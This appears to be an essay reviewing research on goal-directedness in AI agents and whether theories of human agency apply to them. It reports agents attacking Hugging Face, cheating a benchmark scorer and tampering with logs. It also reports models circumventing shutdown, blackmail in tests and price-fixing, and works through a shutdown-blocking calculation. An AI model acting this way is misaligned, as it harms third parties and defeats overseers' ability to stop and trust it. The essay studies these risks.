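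"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested how fully eight models used their capabilities toward a given goal in early 2025. Most fell short of full use, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. When measuring blocks was part of a larger task, every model took fewer measurements per block than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then took one per block. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about them.

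A model with a low score may still have goals. Post-training may have taught it to finish quickly and keep its answers short, and it may be pursuing those aims at the expense of the tower. Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. They also left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions, so we may learn little about current agents from the scores.

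Newer work suggests that agents have become better at keeping to a goal but can still be distracted. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent coped well with intermediate goals and with changes that didn't affect a task's difficulty, but was sensitive to irrelevant cues that looked like goals. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) followed agents over more than 100,000 tokens and found that all drifted from their assigned goals to some degree when they faced competing ones.

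A year later, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that were told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent models mostly kept to the goal under pressure, but when they were given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift. The publisher faces the same risk when its new model takes over copy 7's notes. If copy 7 had begun to skip difficult references, its replacement might do the same even if its instructions hadn't changed.

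### Errors over long tasks

When an agent fails, it may have been pursuing the wrong goal steadily or not pursuing any goal steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to tell these apart by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30. They use

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always gives 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0%. If it gives 10 half the time and 14 the other half, the squared bias and the variance are both 4, so its error-incoherence is 50%. If it alternates between 8 and 12, its average is right, so it has no bias and its error-incoherence is 100%.

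Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance (their incoherence). Task difficulty can't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same task were more incoherent than shorter ones even though they succeeded about as often. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

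A model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model becomes less erratic and more reliable. If its squared bias falls from 5 to 1 and its variance from 5 to 3, its total error drops from 10 to 4 while its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%.

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their evidence for this is indirect, because inconsistent answers don't always come from inconsistent aims. A model might fail different tests on two attempts at a coding task even though it was trying to pass all of them both times. Averaging several answers also removes much of the variance, but an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as sending an email.

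They also make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing, where they worry that bias would come to dominate as models become more capable. Their own tasks had clear targets, and they believe that the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful extent.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR then fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

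P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon is not the time for which an agent can work alone, since an agent may need far less time than a person for the same task.

In its January 2026 table, METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview because it considers higher values unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across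 Domains?* (2025), METR acknowledges the limitation that all the original tasks came from software engineering and research.

A long horizon is evidence that an agent can keep track of a goal through many steps. It doesn't show that the goal is the agent's own, because the goal comes with the task. The same agent might write security software for one user and look for holes in it for the next, and skill at either would raise its score. Evidence that an agent has a goal of its own would have to come from what it does when nobody has given it a goal, or when its instructions conflict with that goal.

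*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared how people and models chose what to practise. People typically learned broadly and built up their skills step by step. Some models exploited the reward, and others did badly throughout, although they were generally capable. Competence at assigned tasks therefore didn't carry over to choosing sensible goals.

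### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym pursued a goal that nobody had assigned them. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from outside systems, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At least one agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious.

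According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. In August, METR published a report by two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three had spent six days at OpenAI and inferred a somewhat different aim, which seemed to be mainly to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked. Summarising the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days on getting the scorer to accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs.

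The investigators had to infer this aim from transcripts and behaviour. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. OpenAI also controlled their access, which drew criticism. But the two accounts of the aim predict different behaviour. Agents that wanted only the answers would have had little reason to study the scorer after getting them. On Dennett's view, if the second account predicts the agents' behaviour better, that is reason enough to attribute the second aim to them.

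Hundreds of agents worked toward much the same end for days, so this was far from a random failure. It fits the exception that Hägele and colleagues make for training that rewards the wrong thing. If training rewarded high scores however the agents obtained them, as Byrnes fears, the agents could have learned to treat the score as the goal. That explanation is plausible but unproven. METR has called for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

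Some of the 700 agents may have joined the attack because the message board made it look like the task, not because they were already disposed to cheat. Each newcomer could read on the board what the others were doing, and *Inherited Goal Drift* found that agents often adopt an aim from the record of another agent's work. Researchers could test this explanation in a closed simulation by giving agents the same benchmark with and without such a board, and by telling some of them that the score would not count. Agents pursuing the score should then stop targeting the scorer, while agents that are only following the board should continue.

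## Which theories of human agency carry over to AI systems?

AI agents broke into Hugging Face. If people had done it, investigators would have asked whether the culprits would resist arrest, whether a penalty would deter others, what the culprits had been thinking, and perhaps what had gone wrong in their upbringing. People can ask much the same questions about the AI agents, but each question relies on a theory of how human agents work, and that theory may depend on something that humans have and LLM agents lack.

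### A test of transfer

One can test whether a theory transfers to an AI system in four steps:

1. State the theory's prediction, and write the premises behind it as conditions.
2. Find the human feature that meets each condition.
3. Ask whether the AI system meets the condition, by the same means or by another.
4. Keep only the predictions whose premises all hold.

Tiredness is a simple example. People who drive for twelve hours make more mistakes, and a night's sleep restores them, because the need for sleep builds up while they are awake. An LLM agent has no such need, but it may still do worse late in a long session because old material in its context interferes with its work. The prediction about mistakes can therefore hold for a different reason. The prediction about rest fails, because an agent left idle overnight starts again with the same weights and the same text. Clearing out its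 context would do more good.

Whether a theory carries over to AI systems depends on how one words its premises. No theory will transfer if the premises mention the hypothalamus, and nearly every theory will if they mention only inputs and outputs. The best wording states the weakest condition that still supports the theory's prediction. If a premise fails for an AI system, the theory gives no reason to believe its prediction about that system, though the prediction may still be true.

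The table gives the results for four theories, two of which make two predictions each. It covers LLM agents because bare models and plain chat assistants meet fewer of the conditions.

| Theory | Premise | Human basis | Status in LLM agents | Resulting prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instrumental convergence: self-preservation | Stopping the agent would set back a lasting goal | Long-term projects | Holds during a task, less so if another copy can finish it | Agents may resist interruption, mainly to protect the task |
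| Instrumental convergence: resources | Resources serve the goal, and no other aim outweighs them | Ambition, limited by scruples | Depends on the task and the training | Agents seek access and computing power in some tasks, to an unknown degree |
| Deterrence | One lasting party expects to lose something it values | One body, memory and property | Mostly fails for a running copy, holds for the company behind it | Penalties work better on companies than on copies |
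| Agreement | The parties expect to deal with each other again | Continuing identity and reputation | Holds only if something lasting carries the record | Cooperation lasts while there is future business to lose |
| Simulation | The other mind works like one's own | Shared physiology and development | Holds in part, through human text | Good guesses about ordinary replies, poor ones in strange situations |
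| Moral upbringing | Experience changes the learner for good and builds on concern for others | Lifelong learning and social drives | Holds in part during training, rarely afterwards | Training can form a character, but later mistakes don't correct it |

### Self-preservation and resources

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He included drives to avoid harm and to acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the idea instrumental convergence: a few means, such as staying in operation, are useful for a wide range of final goals.

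*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that this reasoning doesn't assume that a system values life for its own sake. People avoid death partly because they fear it, which they would do even without plans for the future, and partly because it would end their projects. The reasoning depends only on the second motive, so it can apply to an LLM agent even though the agent has no adrenaline.

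Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley that makes the argument precise. Suppose an agent that runs a shop expects a result worth 10 if it stays on and 2 if its owner switches it off. There is a 50% chance that the owner will press the switch. The agent can block the switch, which cuts the chance to 10%, or press it itself, which raises the chance to 90%. The expected results are

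- leave the switch alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6
- block it: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2
- press it: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

so the agent blocks the switch. If it expected a better result from being off, it would press the switch. Given Thornley's assumptions, only an agent with no preference between the two results can be relied on to leave the switch alone. One assumption is that the agent cares about what happens but not about whether it has tampered with the switch.

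Thorstad doubts that this describes all competent agents. His dog drops disgusting things when asked, although it would rather eat them if nobody objected. An agent could likewise prefer working to stopping in general, but prefer stopping once someone asks. This is a fair reply about whether agents would obey requests to stop, but it is less reassuring about whether they would avoid being asked, since an obedient dog may still learn to eat where nobody can see it.

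An agent also may not do what would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that money would serve many of his goals but that he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Anyone arguing that AI agents will seize power must therefore show that they lack such competing values or hold them too weakly. Anyone arguing that they will permanently disempower humanity must show that almost nothing else matters to them.

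Thorstad thinks language models have more moral understanding than this requires. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it acts during a task. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices in a simulated business, even though it could presumably have explained what is wrong with price-fixing.

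Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the argument. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and that we know nothing about its final goals. Having more power means being able to bring about a wider range of results. Under some precise versions of this definition, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, but many positions can't be ranked by power.

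Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should choose A, which guarantees that it will, over B, which gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one of the four should choose B, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. So we can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing whether it wants to avoid one outcome or reach one.

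Nearly absolute power is different because it serves almost any goal. Tarsney concludes that the argument is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining such power, and may predict little about agents with many rivals, for whom pursuing power is risky. Present LLM agents are mostly in the second situation. Their goals are also far from random, since they come from human text, rewards and prompts. That weakens the case for expecting them to want power by default, but a bad reward could make them want it more than an agent with random goals would.

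It is also unclear what an LLM agent would try to preserve. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) observes that losing one copy of a system is less of a disaster if many are running. Each copy would usually still want to survive, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. This reason is weaker for copies with identical weights. If the publisher stops copy 7 and another copy takes over its notes, the references still get checked. An agent that cares about the references should therefore protect its notes and the job more than itself.

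Experiments on shutdown fit a goal of finishing the assigned task better than a general wish to survive. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Several of the most capable models got around the shutdown and kept solving problems. In a follow-up that Thorstad describes, a team at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in the models it tested when the instructions explained how to comply, and also when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model. Agents that valued their own survival should have resisted being replaced, while agents trying to finish an assigned task had little reason to. The tasks were simple and the stakes were low, so the results don't show how an agent would behave midway through a long project it had strong incentives to complete.

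### Deterrence and agreement

In the simplest model, a penalty deters someone if the expected loss is greater than the gain:

p × L > G

Here p is the chance of getting caught, L is the loss and G is the gain. If a passenger saves £3 by not buying a ticket, and inspectors catch one fare-dodger in 20 and fine her £100, her expected loss is £5, so she does better to buy the ticket. The fine deters her because the person who dodges the fare is also the one who pays the fine, she would miss the money, and she knows about the fine beforehand.

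A running copy of a model may fail the first condition, since it can stop before anyone discovers what it did. It also owns nothing. Chai and Railton nevertheless think penalties could work on AI agents. Limiting an agent's resources or freedom of action would set back its goals, and in AI learning such setbacks function as punishment. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, object that blaming a present-day model seems inconsequential, because it can't go on learning after its release.

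The objection is right about punishment after the event. Developers may well improve the next model by training it on records of what went wrong, but this is ordinary training rather than deterrence. However, deterrence depends on expecting a penalty, which doesn't require new weights. An agent can read in its instructions that it will lose its tools if it cheats, and take this into account if it needs the tools to finish. In the last minutes of the job, it no longer needs them, so the threat gives it no reason not to cheat.

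Agreements between self-interested parties have the same weakness. Suppose two agents trade every day. Each gains 3 from a fair trade, 5 from cheating a partner who trades fairly, and only 1 a day once trust has broken down. If δ is the chance that trading continues for another day, fair dealing pays when

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

For a copy of a model that will stop running tonight, δ is 0. People face last rounds too, but they usually have other relationships to protect, and most of them dislike cheating.

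Something that outlasts the copy, such as a deposit held in an account or a reputation attached to the name "Robin", could supply the missing premise. Chai and Railton expect reputation to affect whether AI agents can trade and form alliances, since agents can keep records of what others have done. Reputation requires a reliable way to identify agents. This is hard even for a self-driving car, because its driving program runs partly in the cloud. Other systems combine many agents in one process, and developers keep updating or replacing them. If the publisher can rename Robin after every broken promise, Robin loses nothing from a bad reputation.

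Self-Aware Systems raises the possibility that a system that has broken the law might agree to write respect for the law into its own goals to avoid confinement, an option human criminals don't have. Developers of today's LLMs don't need such an agreement, because they can retrain the model regardless of its preferences. Deterrence would matter more for an agent whose weights its developers couldn't access, and someone would have to identify that agent and find out what it could lose.

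### Predicting by imagination

People often predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. If a friend drops a tray of glasses in a restaurant, you can tell how she feels without a theory of embarrassment, by imagining that you dropped it and noticing your own reaction. Chai and Railton say that shared physiology and development help guide this kind of simulation. AI agents share neither with us, so the risk that we will misunderstand them, or they us, is much greater.

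LLMs partly meet the premise in another way, because they learned to continue what people write. If you imagine how a patient teacher would answer a confused pupil, you will often come close to what a chat assistant writes. Byrnes's account of imitation would explain why. But LLMs imitate what people write, not how their brains produce it. GPT-4 did well at counting lists of 30 letters and badly with 29, which nobody would predict by imagining doing the counting themselves.

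Imagination also gives mixed results about shutdown. Using it, you would expect that an assistant facing replacement might resort to blackmail, and early versions of some models did so in tests. You would also expect a model to resist more if it knows a more capable system will replace it, but the DeepMind team found the reverse. Since we can't tell in advance which guesses will be right, they are better treated as hypotheses to test experimentally.

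People can also work backward from someone's choices to the beliefs and preferences that would explain them, although many combinations usually fit the same choices. Chai and Railton note that this is just as true between humans, who manage to live together without fully understanding one another. With AI, researchers can also look inside the network and change it, which nobody can do with a friend. The "desperate" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased cheating while the written reasoning stayed composed, so empathizing with the text would not have revealed the vector's effect.

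The premise of simulation, that the other mind works like one's own, holds best between two copies of one model. They have identical weights, whereas even siblings have different brains and childhoods. A copy could predict another by working out what it would do in the same context. This might make it easier for copies to coordinate without communicating, which would be useful to the publisher but worrying in a case like the Hugging Face attack. The agents in that attack had a message board, so we can't tell from the incident whether they could have coordinated without one.

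### Moral upbringing

Chai and Railton propose an "upbringing" for AI agents because they think rules can't cover every case. Applying a rule such as "don't deceive people" requires judgment of situations that comes from practice. Children develop this judgment along with more general skills, such as seeing a situation from several points of view, estimating what an action will cause, and asking for reasons. Norms also vary between societies, so an agent that had only memorised one society's rule would misapply it in another. Chai and Railton cite a study of fifteen small-scale societies, all of which had ideas of fairness that people would pay to enforce. Those that made their living more collectively had more egalitarian ideas of what was fair.

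Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, estimates that humans take about 20 years to develop full agency. At around four or five, children begin to understand that other people have minds, and form memories of events that happened to them. The ability to make complex plans develops fully only in adolescence. Meanwhile, the brain coats its long-distance connections with myelin, a fatty insulation they need to work properly. This happens fastest in the first five years and again in adolescence. Mumford, a mathematician, thinks an AI office assistant should likewise begin as an apprentice, learning its co-workers' jobs and personalities and remembering all its mistakes.

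An upbringing of this kind requires at least that experience permanently change the learner and that the learner already care about something teachers can build on, such as approval. Reinforcement learning meets the first requirement during training. After release, a model with fixed weights could keep its history only in files, which are poorly suited to storing a skill like tact. Human text and earlier rewards provide some substitute for already caring about something, but experiments on emergent misalignment showed that narrow training can quickly undo it.

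Developers also have advantages over parents. They can repeat the training with one change and compare the results, and they can test the finished model's character in thousands of situations before release. But a flaw in a model reaches every copy on the day of release, whereas a child makes her first serious mistakes one at a time, usually near an adult. The case for careful training therefore carries over well to AI systems, but the hope that an agent will outgrow its faults through experience mostly does not.

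Chai and Railton also propose educating users. Societies require people to pass a test before they drive, but let them direct highly capable AI agents without any training.

### One kind of thing, several parts, or a useful label

The four theories transfer to different degrees, which is surprising if agency is one kind of thing, because a good theory of agency should then apply to every agent, much as the principles of flight apply to both bats and aeroplanes. The best argument that agency is one kind of thing is that agents face the same problems whatever they are made of. A system that pursues a goal in changing conditions has to detect its current situation, compare its options and correct its errors. Chai and Railton call their seven capacities a "functional kind" because together they let a system do this. Mumford, following Marr, thinks AI systems and brains have to solve the same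 problems, so one theory of the computation should cover both.

This supports applying instrumental convergence to AI systems, since that theory concerns what any goal requires. It gives much less support to applying deterrence theory, because an agent can have all seven capacities without owning property or existing long enough to be tried. Alignment researchers who accept that instrumental convergence carries over can learn about LLM agents from proofs and from small artificial agents.

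Another position is that agency consists of goals, knowledge of one's situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act. One person usually has all of these, but different people can also supply them. A doctor treating a patient in a coma makes the plans and carries them out, while the goal comes from the patient's known wishes. A career coach makes plans to reach a client's goal. In an LLM agent, the goal may come from the user's prompt, the plan from the model and the ability to act from the harness.

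If an AI system's goal, planner and tools are separate parts, researchers should apply each theory of agency to the part it concerns. They could keep the goal in text that anyone can read, restrict the tools, and check the planner separately for aims of its own. People can plan for a goal they don't share, as when they work out how a burglar might get into their house. But the parts of a trained network may not separate so cleanly. Studies of model preferences suggest that post-trained models favour some outcomes regardless of the prompt, and these preferences could distort their plans.

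On a third view, agency is a convenient summary of facts about how a system makes and carries out decisions, not a natural kind (a real division in the world). Derek Parfit took a similar view of personal identity, which he thought consisted only in facts about psychological and physical continuity. The summary works well for people but may mislead us about AI, especially if we assume that every agent is an imperfect version of an ideal utility maximiser and will become more like one as it improves.

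The money pump argument is supposed to show that agents face pressure in this direction, but it works only against certain preferences. Suppose Anna would rather be a good lawyer than a bad one, and a good writer than a bad one, but she neither prefers one of the two good careers nor is exactly indifferent between them. Her preferences violate completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A trader might try to move her from good lawyer to bad writer to bad lawyer. She can protect herself by never giving up a career for one that isn't strictly better, without having to rank law against writing.

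Researchers who take this view would study how a particular model and harness make decisions rather than assume that a goal-maximiser will emerge. They might also worry that describing AI systems as ruthless maximisers could help make them so once those descriptions enter the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* gives this worry some support. The main objection is that companies want systems that can run a business or trade shares, and will train them to pursue goals reliably whether or not agency is a natural kind.

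### Agency that others grant

Timaite and Castelle go further, arguing that agency is something people ascribe to one another in social settings, not a property of an individual system. They think this is inseparable from holding one another to account. An agent in their sense has obligations, and others can judge what it does. They ask whether you would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return. If the question sounds absurd, they say, people don't yet treat the system as an agent in the full sense.

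They recommend that society grant agency to AI systems the way it grants licences. California, for example, has granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars to operate. They also warn of "agency washing", in which a company escapes blame for its product by presenting it as an independent agent.

This account explains well who must answer for harm, but it is a poor guide to what a system will do. In the July attack, the programs would have compromised Hugging Face's servers whether or not anyone called them agents. Timaite and Castelle criticise studies of deception in which researchers tell a model in the prompt that it wants something and then find that it schemes to get it, because these researchers have assumed an agent from the start. That criticism doesn't apply to the July attack, since nobody had told the programs to want to break in.

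Chai and Railton's comparison with companies also concerns accountability. A company can own property that belongs to none of its members, and it can be politically neutral even though all of them vote. AI agents could also learn the norms that apply to companies, such as those against deception and breaking agreements. At present, responsibility for an AI agent falls on its producer or user. Chai and Railton think this will become harder to sustain. They imagine a self-driving car that has passed every safety test and has a careful human on board, but still causes an accident.

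A company has a registered identity, assets, and people who would mind a fine. A law could give an AI agent the first two by assigning it a registration number and requiring a deposit. Supplying people who would mind a fine would be harder, and the agent's owner could start an unregistered copy in minutes. An AI agent with its own legal liability might then serve mainly as a shell for its owner, as Timaite and Castelle fear. To prevent this, the law could keep the producer liable as well.

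### More brain-like systems

Some of the premises would hold more firmly for a system built more like a brain, with a continuing memory, drives of its own and weights that keep changing after release. Such a system would lose more if it were shut down, because a file of notes could not restore what it had learned, unless the developers had copied its current weights. Deterrence would work better because the system would have something to lose throughout the time between an offence and its penalty. It could also keep the skills it learned in an apprenticeship.

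Simulation, or understanding a system by imagining ourselves in its place, might work much worse for a brain-like AI than for an LLM, even if the brain-like AI shares more of our machinery. An LLM gets human-like habits by imitating human text, whereas Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to have only the motives that its reward function gives it. Mumford, who has a similar fear, thinks all natural life has a drive to control its environment and a drive to nurture its young, and that AI agents will have the power without any understanding of nurture.

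For researchers who think agency is one kind of thing, theorems about power and shutdown would matter most in these systems, and the urgent task would be to design a drive that functions like human social instincts. Those who prefer to see agency as a set of separable parts would try to keep the parts from merging. Mumford's proposal would partly do this. He calls it a Shesha architecture, after a many-headed serpent in Hindu mythology. One central LLM is the body, and each job has a separate head that chooses actions, as the frontal lobe does in a person. Developers could inspect or remove one head without touching the rest, but a fault in the body would affect every head.

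Researchers who doubt that agency is a natural kind would expect a brain-like system to be a bundle of impulses and habits, as people are, and would want to know how it resolves conflicts among them. Those who think society grants agency would ask what the system must demonstrate before society recognises it as an agent. That question is harder to answer for a system that keeps learning, because it would change somewhat after passing any test.
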